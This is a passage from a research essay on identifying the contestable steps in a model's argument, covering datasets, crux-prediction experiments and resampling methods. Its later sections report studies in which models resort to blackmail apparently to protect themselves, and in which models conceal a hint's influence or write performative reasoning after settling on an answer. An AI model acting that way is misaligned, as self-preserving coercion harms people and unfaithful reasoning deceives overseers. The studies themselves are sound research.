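A simpler approach would rank steps by how much an answer could change the reader's belief in C. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an answer multiplies or divides the odds of C. Suppose a reader gives S a probability of 0.5 and, using the dependence from case 1, gives C a probability of 0.55. Learning that few jobs are lost multiplies the odds of C by about 7, and learning that many are lost divides them by about 5.

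Another claim might be that the new minimum would close half the country's restaurants. The reader gives this a 1 percent chance of being true, and learning that it was true would lower their probability for C to 0.02, dividing the odds by 60. The restaurant claim therefore ranks far ahead by largest ratio. But its value of information is only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.40 for S, because the reader will almost certainly learn that the claim is false.

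Weighting each ratio by the probability of the answer helps in this example but doesn't fix the problem. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, points out that an answer that rules out a hypothesis has an infinite ratio, so even a one-in-a-million chance of that answer makes the question infinitely useful by this measure. Measured by entropy, the restaurant claim would still be worth about 0.01 bits if it ruled out C. Nelson also found that people's judgments in an experiment strongly contradicted the ratio measure, and calls it "normatively flawed and empirically unjustified".

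People seem drawn to remote possibilities when asked for cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on AI risk, and noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. They add that their interview technique may have encouraged this. A model trained on people's answers could learn the same tendency.

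### Correlated steps and shaky inputs

The value of two steps together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If "few jobs are lost" and "few workers have their hours cut" are always both true or both false, each is worth 0.28 bits to A in case 1, and the two together are still worth 0.28. Other pairs are worth more than the sum. If a reader accepts a conclusion only when two independent steps both hold, and gives each step a probability of 0.5, either step alone is worth 0.31 bits, but the pair is worth 0.81.

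A model that scores steps one at a time can overrate a group of near-duplicates, or underrate twenty small forecasts that matter only together. Avoiding these errors means asking about combinations, but there are too many to ask about them all. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen combinations of answers, and twenty have more than a million. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, while McCaslin and colleagues asked a small group of forecasters about sets of four questions.

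Small changes in the probabilities people give can also change the result a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the equivalents of P(C), P(S) and P(C|S) and calculated P(C|not S) from them. In case 1, A's answers would be 0.76, 0.8 and 0.9, which imply that P(C|not S) is 0.2. If A had said 0.95 instead of 0.9, P(C|not S) would be 0 and A's value of information would double to 0.57 bits. At 0.96, P(C|not S) would be negative, which is impossible. Asking for all four probabilities takes one more question and exposes such inconsistencies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* software has a separate function for people who give all four.

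Even a careful answer can be ambiguous, because a question like "How confident would you be in C if few jobs were lost?" can be read in two ways. The reader might assume that everything else stays the same, or might work out what else would be true in such a world, for instance that employers had been underpaying workers and could afford the raise. In the second case, the measured effect of S includes some of the effect of other steps. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered in the second way, so they avoid saying whether people thought an event would itself raise or lower the risk.

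Many people can't give these numbers. According to *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, it is hard to get almost anyone, including experts, to express their beliefs as probabilities. Market prices solve only part of the problem. Dai and colleagues could see how a price moved after an answer but not how it would have moved after the opposite answer, so they report averages over many questions instead of a value for each. Easier substitutes include asking readers to rate how central a step is and having a model rewrite the argument many times from that step onward.

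The easiest number to collect for flagging is probably the reader's probability that the step is true. If one group of experts says 0.95 and another says 0.05, small errors in these estimates won't hide the disagreement. Whether the disagreement matters still depends on how likely readers think the conclusion is if the step is true and if it is false. Rough estimates of those two probabilities are often enough to discard a dispute that hardly affects the conclusion, such as the one over what the first minimum wage law's supporters hoped it would do.

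## Collecting examples of which steps people attack

To learn which steps to flag, a model needs examples of arguments with the steps people reject marked. The ideal label for a step would be a set of probabilities from informed readers on both sides, but collecting those takes a lot of expert time. Researchers have mostly used objections people had already made in public, or asked experts to judge how good an objection is.

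### Attacks in a public forum

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A poster whose view changes replies with a delta symbol (Δ), so each discussion shows what people objected to and whether the objection persuaded the poster.

In *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) collected discussions from January 2014 to September 2019 and automatically labelled the sentences of each post. A sentence counts as attacked if a direct reply to the post quotes it or contains a sentence that shares at least four words with it, not counting common words such as "the". It counts as successfully attacked if that reply, or a later comment in the same thread, wins a delta. For this second label, they ignored comments that quote more than three passages, because some of the quotes may have been unrelated to the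 change of view.

The rule is easy to apply and produces a lot of data. Across 43,160 posts with at least one attacked sentence, it marks 199,771 of 688,010 sentences as attacked, or 29 percent. Of the attacked sentences, 13,752 count as successfully attacked. The labels are also fairly precise. Jo and colleagues checked 500 comments and found only one that quoted sentences just to agree with them.

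An unmarked sentence is harder to interpret. If someone posted the wage argument and a comment quoted "few jobs are lost", the rule would mark that line. If a café owner replied "you're forgetting small businesses", the rule would mark nothing, because the comment quotes nothing and the post doesn't state the premise the owner rejects. Jo and colleagues tried to identify such attacks by hand, using 100 pairs of posts and comments without quotes. They dropped the idea because a student needed two and a half minutes per comment and came to different results from one of the researchers. A model trained on these labels should treat an unmarked sentence as unknown, since readers may have disputed it without quoting it or never considered it.

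Two of the researchers also read 156 attacks to find out why people made them. The most common reason, at 19 percent, was that the sentence is true but does not support the main claim. The next most common were that the sentence overlooks cases pointing to the opposite judgment (18 percent) and that it has exceptions (17 percent). Only 12 percent of the attacks said that the sentence was false. When people attack a sentence as true but irrelevant, they dispute the inference drawn from it, but the label marks the premise, so a model that learned from such labels would flag premises that nobody disputes.

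The sentences people attack also differ from those where an attack changes someone's mind. The figures below are odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 0.5 means half the odds. The last column compares successful attacks with failed ones.

| Sentence in the post | Odds of attack | Odds that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| Tells a personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
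| Gives a definition | no clear effect | 1.32 |
| Admits to confusion | no clear effect | 1.29 |
| Has a negative tone | 1.34 | no clear effect |

People tend to attack negative sentences and avoid citations, although attacks on citations succeed more often. So the "attacked" label partly measures how tempting a sentence is to attack. The delta is a better label for flagging, since it suggests that the sentence was a crux for at least the poster. But it also depends on how well the challenger argued, and Jo and colleagues warn that skill and reputation could explain some of these associations. A failed attack may only mean that the reply was poor.

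They found another useful signal on Kialo, a debating site where users attach arguments for and against to individual statements. When the Kialo statements resembling a sentence had about twice as many responses, the odds of an attack on the sentence were 30 percent higher and the odds of success were 18 percent higher. For example, one poster cited the expulsion of sixty Russian diplomats as a sign of American aggression. A successful challenger replied that Russia could replace them, and Kialo already had a statement similar to that reply. Kialo's debates could also supply labels directly, because each objection is attached to a particular statement.

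Jo and colleagues then tested whether a program could pick the sentence that people attacked. Their best model used BERT, a language model from 2018. Its first choice was an attacked sentence 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for three undergraduates and 35.9 percent for a random choice. For successfully attacked sentences, the model scored 28.3 percent, the undergraduates 27.8 percent and a random choice 18.9 percent. Choosing the longest sentence scored 42.9 percent for attacked sentences and 22.3 percent for successfully attacked ones. Part of the longest sentence's score may come from the labelling rule, because a long sentence has more words for a comment to share.

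These scores are too old to show much about what a current model could do. Later research using the forum has mostly addressed other questions. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) splits discussions into argumentative units and estimates the strength of each, but its goal is to predict whether the whole discussion persuades. When its language models are used alone, they output only a yes or a no. Ajjour and colleagues include a task in which models label each claim yes or no for whether it is weak and needs revision. Jo and colleagues released their data, so someone could rerun the original test with a current model.

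### Marking the weak spot by hand

Trained annotators can label arguments that nobody has attacked in public, and can record the kind of weakness they see. In *FOCUS*, Pothong, Shimmei and colleagues (2025) did this for 440 short arguments from ChangeMyView. Annotators checked each argument for ten types of weakness, such as a vague term, missing evidence or a doubtful cause, and highlighted the passage responsible for each one they found. An eleventh category covers arguments with none of these weaknesses. The purpose was to help students by turning each annotation into a question about their reasoning.

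One of the arguments is that products like gasoline, soda, alcohol and cigarettes should carry a large sales tax, because gasoline pollutes the air and heavy use of the others raises public healthcare costs. The annotators highlighted the sentence about the tax and labelled it "weak evidence". That makes sense as feedback to a student, but the highlighted sentence is the conclusion, so someone who doubts it still has to work out whether the problem is the claim about healthcare costs or the unstated premise that a tax is the right response to them.

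After three rounds of practice and discussion, the annotators agreed well on the types, scoring between 0.63 and 1 on a measure that corrects for lopsided answers. They also agreed well on the passages, though their rule of choosing the first passage when several fitted made this easier. An argument's most contestable step may well come later, so these labels are better for teaching a model what a weakness looks like than which weakness matters most.

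Models did poorly on this task. On the 140 arguments used for development, the passages GPT-4 chose had an average overlap of 0.16 with those chosen by at least two annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. Including passages chosen by only one annotator raised this to 0.19. Some errors came from reacting to single words. One argument contrasts prison, where people can learn from their actions, with hell, where they can "never" redeem themselves. GPT-4 treated "never" as a sign of overgeneralization, while the annotators thought the argument had failed to consider other perspectives and change over time. GPT-4, like BERT, is now an old model, but a newer one could also flag a strong word instead of a disputed claim.

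Even when an objection has already been written, people can disagree about which step it attacks. *Identification of Multiple Logical Interpretations in Counter-Arguments* (Wang, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument against the death penalty on the grounds that it makes executioners suffer. The reply is that executioners may see themselves as protecting society. This could mean that they suffer less than claimed, which attacks the premise, or that protecting society is a reason to keep the penalty, which accepts the premise but attacks the conclusion.

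Wang and colleagues had three experts answer thirteen yes-or-no questions about the logic of each of 134 such replies. At least one expert answered yes in 719 cases, but all three did so in only 186. The experts then discussed 50 of the cases where they had disagreed, and judged the "yes" reasonable in 49 of them, so most of these disagreements were evidently not mistakes. Someone matching objections to the steps of an argument should therefore keep every reasonable match, perhaps with the share of annotators who chose it, instead of assigning each objection to only one step.

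### Expert ratings of critiques

Marks from forum users and annotators show where people object, but they give little evidence of whether the objections are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Their dataset, later named LMCA, covers what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Most questions in philosophy are of this kind, and so is the value judgment in "the gains outweigh the losses". Cooper and colleagues assume that people who disagree on the answer to such a question can often still agree on how good a particular argument about it is.

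Each entry pairs a position, which may be one line or a whole essay, with a critique and at least one expert's ratings. The positions come from books, magazines, blogs, student coursework and language models, among other sources. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad it would be for the position if the attacked claims were false |
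| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength |

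One set of entries comes very close to the examples a flagging model needs. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

(1) Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

(2) Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.

(3) So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another is against premise 2, because the argument works only if we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three raters gave both critiques the maximum for centrality, since either would ruin the argument if it were right. For strength, they gave the first critique 0, 0 and 0.1, and all gave the second 1. Premise 1 only states what someone believes, and a person with no moral views could accept it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mistakenly gave the first critique 0.9 for both strength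 and overall score. A model that flagged premise 1 as the contestable step would be making the same mistake.

Centrality is close to dependence. In an example from the rubric, the position holds that X and Y each have a 50 percent chance of being true, independently, and that either would make Z true. If X is false, the probability of Z falls from 75 percent to 50 percent, a drop of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about one third. By the same calculation, an attack on "few jobs are lost" has a centrality of 0.74 for the reader whose confidence in the $15 minimum would fall from 0.76 to 0.2 if many jobs were lost. For a reader whose confidence would fall from 0.32 to 0.2, it is 0.38. The rubric avoids this variation by having raters imagine someone who already found the position convincing. Flagging steps for sceptical readers would also require those readers' confidence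 levels.

### Why only the product counts

Raters often can't score centrality consistently, because a critique rarely states exactly which claim it is attacking. This limits scores that would otherwise be very useful as labels for dependence. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a critique arguing that approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it fails some criterion. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. The critique is central but weak if it targets the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and strong but hardly central if it targets only the claim that approval voting meets this one.

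The same thing would happen with a critic who says that a $15 minimum wage would raise restaurant prices and is therefore a bad policy. One rater might give this critique 0.9 for centrality and 0.2 for strength, and another might give it the reverse. Both products are 0.18, and both raters think the critique does the policy little damage. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements over the separate scores and use only the product when they compare models with raters.

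The product is a reasonable measure of how far a critique refutes a position, but it doesn't measure how much the argument depends on a step. A product of 0.2 could come from a weak attack on a vital step or a strong attack on a minor one, and perhaps only the vital step should be flagged. Numbering the steps first and asking raters which one the critique attacks would probably remove much of the ambiguity, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some would remain.

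The rubric also has raters ignore some of the best evidence that a step is contestable. Only arguments about the subject itself count towards strength, so the critique "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets zero. Bare disagreement scores low too. If someone argues that only 10 percent of people have some property, "which isn't many", a critic who just answers that 10 percent is quite a lot adds nothing. The same goes for answering the wage argument with "one job in fifty isn't few". These rules are sensible for judging critiques, but a flag is supposed to mark a step that informed people reject, even if nobody has yet written a good argument against it.

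### How far the raters agree

Carefully rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so rating all 951 pairs in the 2025 version once would take between 80 and 240 hours. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. The raters couldn't see where a critique came from, although it was often obvious when a language model had written it.

When two ratings were far apart, the raters discussed the case and could add a revised rating. The dataset keeps the original too. For a more thorough test, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a scale that combines the criteria, the raters' scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final average before the meetings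 and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterward. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct could still agree closely on its strength. That supports Cooper and colleagues' premise, but the final scores were not independent, because the raters had discussed them together.

Three large disagreements remained. One was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique said that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this right into account. The spread of the ratings is more interesting for flagging than their average of 0.42, which is the obvious measure of the critique's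 quality. The spread may show that informed people weigh the right differently, which can't be seen in a dataset with one rating for most critiques.

Relying on one rater is therefore a larger problem for flagging than for ranking critiques. Cooper's ratings are a good guide to the other raters' judgments. On the 209 critiques that both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 on the combined scale, while scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.21. But the raters are a small group who worked on the project together or helped with it, and economists from rival schools might not have agreed as closely. A model trained on these ratings would learn what Cooper finds convincing, and even if that judgment is excellent, it may not show where others would disagree.

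Another problem is that a judge fine-tuned on the ratings could score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, whereas the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Using only human-written critiques removes the clearest version of this shortcut. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this in a test of models as raters, which uses 763 critiques of 287 positions.

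### The larger dataset and current scores

By August 2026 LMCA had grown from 951 critiques to 1,461, covering 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,140 ratings, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The dataset is not public, but researchers can ask Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for access.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal rater would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues reported in August that the best models were still well below this, and loosely estimated that they would get close in about a year.

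LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40 percent is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and a set of questions on decision theory. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 73.6, out of an achievable score of about 91. It must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since full marks on the other two parts would contribute only 40 points.

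Models have clearly become good judges of critiques, and the best ones may soon agree with the raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. This is of limited help with flagging, because the LMCA score uses only the overall rating, so a model could score well without being able to identify which step a critique attacks. The model being scored is also given the critique, whereas a model flagging its own argument has to think of the objection first.

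### From other people's arguments to the model's own

Nearly all of these labels are on texts the model didn't write. Many of the attacks on ChangeMyView posts target careless exceptions and irrelevant points. A capable model would make fewer such mistakes, and its most contestable step may be a calmly worded value judgment, unlike the sentences forum users quote. If it were trained only on the forum, it might search its own argument for sloppy wording, find none, and flag the least polished sentence.

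LMCA does include 68 positions written mainly by models, but the ratings are for critiques, and nobody has recorded which steps of those positions informed readers accept. Models could extend the ratings with little expert work. Cooper and colleagues found that a model given the rubric and a few rated critiques of a position can rate a new critique of it fairly accurately. A new argument has no rated critiques, however, so experts would have to supply some before the method could work as described.

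To get the missing examples, developers would show the model's own argument, in numbered steps, to readers with opposing views and have each reader accept or reject every step. Recording acceptance as well as rejection would solve the problem of silence on the forum, and a space for "something is missing here" would capture the café owner's objection. This costs far more per argument than collecting quotes, so it makes sense to train first on the large public datasets and save the expensive labels for the end. The readers who supply these labels should not also sit on the expert panel that later tests the flags, or the test would partly measure how well the model had learned those readers' opinions.

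## Finding the disputed steps in a model's reasoning without further training

Labels from readers with opposing views are expensive, so it makes sense to first test how well an existing model can locate disputed steps without extra training. The simplest approach is to ask the model, before it answers, which questions its conclusion will depend on. Another is to have it write an answer and then identify the premises the answer relies on. A third is to sample many answers to the same question and look for points where they differ. For the wage argument, thirty sampled recommendations might differ on whether restaurants would cut staff or raise prices.

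Reber and colleagues compared these approaches on forecasting questions, where every rollout ends in a definite prediction. The cruxes that models named in advance overlapped little with the ones on which their rollouts later differed. Cruxes taken from one finished rollout matched these much better but still left many out.

### How the comparison worked

One set of questions came from March Madness, a US college basketball tournament. A model wrote three scouting reports for each team. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, then forecast each of 59 games nine times, once for each pairing of the two teams' reports. The other set covered 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. Each event got 30 rollouts, each with its own web searches (one of the 450 rollouts was lost).

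A model found cruxes across rollouts by reading two at a time and listing the factual questions to which they gave opposite answers. It compared all 36 pairs from the nine rollouts, including pairs that picked the same winner, because two rollouts can pick the same team for conflicting reasons. One might predict that the team will keep possession, while the other predicts that it will lose the ball often but make up for that with rebounds.

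These comparisons produced many rewordings of the same question. A second program therefore scored how likely answering one crux was to answer another, and a clustering procedure grouped the cruxes that scored high with each other. After grouping, two rollouts of a typical game gave 4 distinct cruxes and nine gave 28. The number was still rising at nine rollouts, so more rollouts would probably have found more cruxes. On Metaculus, the number levelled off at about 5.

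For each game or event, Reber and colleagues then clustered 25 predicted cruxes and 25 discovered ones as a single set. They measured overlap as the share of clusters that contained at least one crux of each kind.

### How a score can fall below chance

The overlap is hard to interpret on its own, because a cluster with only one crux can never be shared between predicted and discovered cruxes. The permutation baseline corrects for this by keeping the clusters fixed, shuffling the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the cruxes many times, and averaging the resulting overlap.

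Suppose a model predicts three cruxes for the wage argument, all about job losses, and a comparison of its rollouts discovers three others:

| Cluster | Predicted | Discovered | Chance of being shared after a shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will many jobs be lost? | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Will restaurant prices rise? | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| Would a wage subsidy do more good? | 0 | 1 | 0% |

No cluster is shared, so the overlap is zero. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six cruxes carry the label "predicted". In 2 of them, all the cruxes in the first cluster get the same label, so it is shared in the other 18. The second cluster is shared in 12 of the 20, and the last can't be shared. The baseline is the average of 90, 60 and 0 percent, or 50 percent. For a cluster of c cruxes, when n of the N cruxes are predicted ones, the general formula is

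chance of being shared = 1 − [choose(n, c) + choose(N − n, c)] / choose(N, c)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a.

The baseline is the overlap we would expect if both lists were drawn at random from the same pool, which is a fairly demanding standard for a prediction. The overlap falls below the baseline when the cruxes in each list resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other list. This doesn't mean the model would have done better by guessing, because random questions about the economy would probably also have an overlap near zero.

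### The results

| Questions | Source of the cruxes | Overlap with discovered cruxes | Permutation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | One rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one discovered crux was how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. On Frontier, the model predicted that the airline's cash would matter, but the rollouts differed over more specific points, such as how to interpret a rival's bankruptcy.

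When Reber and colleagues randomly split the discovered basketball cruxes into two halves, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted cruxes overlapped with the discovered ones, so the discovered cruxes were not simply too varied for any list to match.

The single-rollout test excluded any discovered crux that came from a pair including that rollout. In basketball, the cruxes from one rollout then fell 6.4 points short of their baseline, while the predicted cruxes fell 26.8 points short of theirs on the same reduced lists. One rollout still isn't enough, because its roughly 12 cruxes per game matched 28.6 percent of the discovered ones, while a random draw of the same size would have matched 37.8 percent. On Metaculus, the test found no measurable shortfall, but one would have been hard to detect with 15 events and large clusters.

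Extracting cruxes from each rollout separately and pooling the lists worked almost as well as comparing pairs. In basketball, the overlap was 28.2 percent, against 30.8 percent for the pairwise baseline. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many rollouts. Comparing pairs is still cheap. At the prices Reber and colleagues used, comparing all 36 pairs for a game cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, not counting the rollouts. Predicting the cruxes cost about 1 cent, and extracting them from one finished rollout cost about a tenth of a cent.

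### Vagueness, strictness and other models

The predicted cruxes were vaguer than the discovered ones, which could have caused the mismatch. In basketball, only 32 percent of predicted cruxes included a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91 percent of discovered cruxes. When the prompt required specific cruxes, 97 percent included a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17 percent. The gap below the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because more specific cruxes formed smaller clusters, which lowered the baseline. Making the discovered cruxes vaguer left the gap about the same.

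The gap also held under a stricter and a looser definition of "the same crux", ranging from 26 to 36 points across the two sets of questions. Three models with downloadable weights, from different developers, all fell below their baselines on the basketball questions too. Models were at most about one point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. Predicting where a set of forecasts will differ therefore seems to be hard whichever model wrote them, and the problem is unlikely to be specific to self-knowledge.

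### What the mismatch means for flags

These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's advance list of its own cruxes, but they are limited evidence about flagging. The models were mostly small. The strongest, gpt-5.4, predicted the Metaculus cruxes from the question text, without the web results that the rollouts would find. Some of the basketball rollouts may have differed only because one scouting report mentioned a fact that another left out. A model that had read all the reports would have no reason to expect a dispute about that fact.

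The program that matched cruxes is another weak point. Reber and colleagues chose its instructions by checking them against a language model's labels for 2,000 pairs of cruxes. The language model labeled 34 of those pairs as matches, and only 3 of the 34 linked a predicted crux to a discovered one. Pairs of that kind determine the overlap, so the program's accuracy on them is unknown.

Every crux also counted equally, however much its answer would have changed the forecast. Weighting cruxes by value of information might narrow or widen the gap, and Reber and colleagues leave that question to later work.

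The largest limitation is that disagreement among a model's rollouts differs from disagreement among people. Rollouts can differ over a fact that anyone could look up, such as how many turnovers Iowa State forced in an earlier game. They can also all share a premise that people dispute, such as the one the café owner rejects, and comparing them would then miss it. A model asked in advance might well name that premise, since its training data includes many arguments about whose interests count. The predicted cruxes could therefore match human disagreement better than they match disagreement among the model's rollouts, but nobody has tested this.

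Models can't always reproduce human disagreement on request. In one case from *Bridging the Gap* (2025), five annotators split three to two over a label, but a model asked to predict all five labels gave the same one each time.

### Comparing different models

Models from different developers are trained differently, so comparing them may expose disputes that repeated samples from one model miss. In classification tasks, models tend to disagree about the same texts that people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, PhD students trained in the field, also classified the texts. The models disagreed more often on texts that the researchers had disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions made both people and models disagree less,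 so part of the disagreement had been about what a category meant.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, found a similar pattern in maths tutoring. Three models labelled 825 things that tutors had said. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority label matched the one agreed by two education experts. This shows that the cases were hard for models, but not necessarily that experts would dispute them. The researchers also gave models the profiles and writings of individual experts to imitate, but this changed the labels much less than using models from different companies. Anyone looking for disputes about the minimum wage would probably learn more from several companies' models than from one model playing economists of rival schools.

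A single model's hesitation is a less dependable signal. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions the human annotators disagreed on. But *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested models on finding unstated legal citations in French court decisions, and most made more false identifications where legal experts disagreed. They were no less confident in those cases.

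A step may be contestable even when models agree on it. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.73 with one another and the physicians scored 0.77 among themselves, but each model scored between 0 and 0.32 with the physicians' consensus. Searching for disagreement among the models would have found few disputed cases, even though the models and the physicians often disagreed.

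Several models can also miss the same point of view. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four were over 92 percent accurate on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but they divided the arguments into very different sets of themes, with one model averaging 137 themes and another 237. Giving the models an expert's list of categories removed the deepest disagreements, but Najera and colleagues think this suppressed the disagreements rather than settling them. A fixed list of steps could hide disputes in the same way.

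They also had a person label 40 of the comments, then revise those labels after seeing the models' labels. The revised labels often contained a framing that none of the models had produced. So while it is reasonable to look harder at a step when models disagree about it, their agreement is weak evidence that the step needs no flag.

### Resampling from a step

Comparing answers shows where they differ, but a difference may not affect the conclusion. To test whether a model's conclusion depends on a step, one can keep everything before the step, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and see how often the answer changes. If 90 of 100 completions recommend the $15 minimum when the reasoning includes "few jobs are lost", but only 40 of 100 do when the model writes something else there, the recommendation depends heavily on that step. This is close to the dependence measured for readers,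 except that the replacement might be a remark about prices instead of the claim that many jobs are lost.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. They chose ten hard maths questions that it answered correctly between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At each sentence they:

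1. sampled 100 rollouts that continued from that sentence
2. sampled 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place
3. kept only those from the second group whose new sentence had a clearly different meaning
4. measured how far the final answers in the two groups differed.

One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led it to the right answer, 19. The share of correct completions had been falling steadily until sentence 13, which raised it sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and demands an immediate answer, missed the importance of this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

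Across the ten questions, sentences that set a plan or went back on an earlier idea mattered more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. If arguments about policy work similarly, the sentence to examine may be an early one such as "I'll judge this by its effect on low-wage workers", since it determines which facts the model considers afterwards. This is a guess, because the study was small and used problems with right answers. The method also takes a lot of compute. The average chain had 144 sentences, so testing each sentence with 100 new completions would take 14,400 completions per chain.

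A model may also restate a removed step a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stays out of the whole chain. The paper applies the method to a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. The reason a model gives for a decision may therefore have little influence on it.

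Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the chain changed the models' behaviour much less than replacements sampled from the same model at the same point. Someone who pasted "many jobs are lost" into the model's reasoning might see little change in the recommendation and wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on job losses. A fairer test is to sample until the model itself writes that many jobs are lost, and continue from there.

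### When the real reason is not in the text

All of these methods examine text that the model has written, and that text can leave out what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer, or hint, in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it, and presented the result as an ordinary solution. Long explanations are not necessarily honest, since *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

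Those two models date from early 2025. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for a related problem in nine open models by estimating from their internal activity when each had settled on an answer. On average, these estimates matched what the text had revealed so far at only 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches they classified, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing that text left accuracy essentially unchanged. All nine models had 32 billion parameters or fewer and were answering benchmark questions, so the figures could be quite different for a leading model giving policy advice.

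A hidden influence may not be traceable to any one step. On 40 multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and added it piece by piece to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. A model biased towards the recommendation the user seems to want might similarly choose slightly more favourable evidence at every step, and flagging one step would not reveal that bias.

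Changing the prompt can reveal some of these influences. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt and samples new answers to see what caused it. In one case, familiar input names led a model to misdescribe the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake.

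The same test would work on the wage question. One could ask the model thirty times with a sentence saying that the user owns a café, and thirty times without it. If the recommendation changes but the written steps never mention the café, something outside those steps has influenced the answer. Readers can still assess the written argument, since a step is equally contestable whether or not the model relied on it. An overseer who wants to know why the model gave that advice would have to run the edited prompts, because their effects are hard to predict. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them helped it predict which edits would change the behaviour.

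## Training a model to find faults in reasoning

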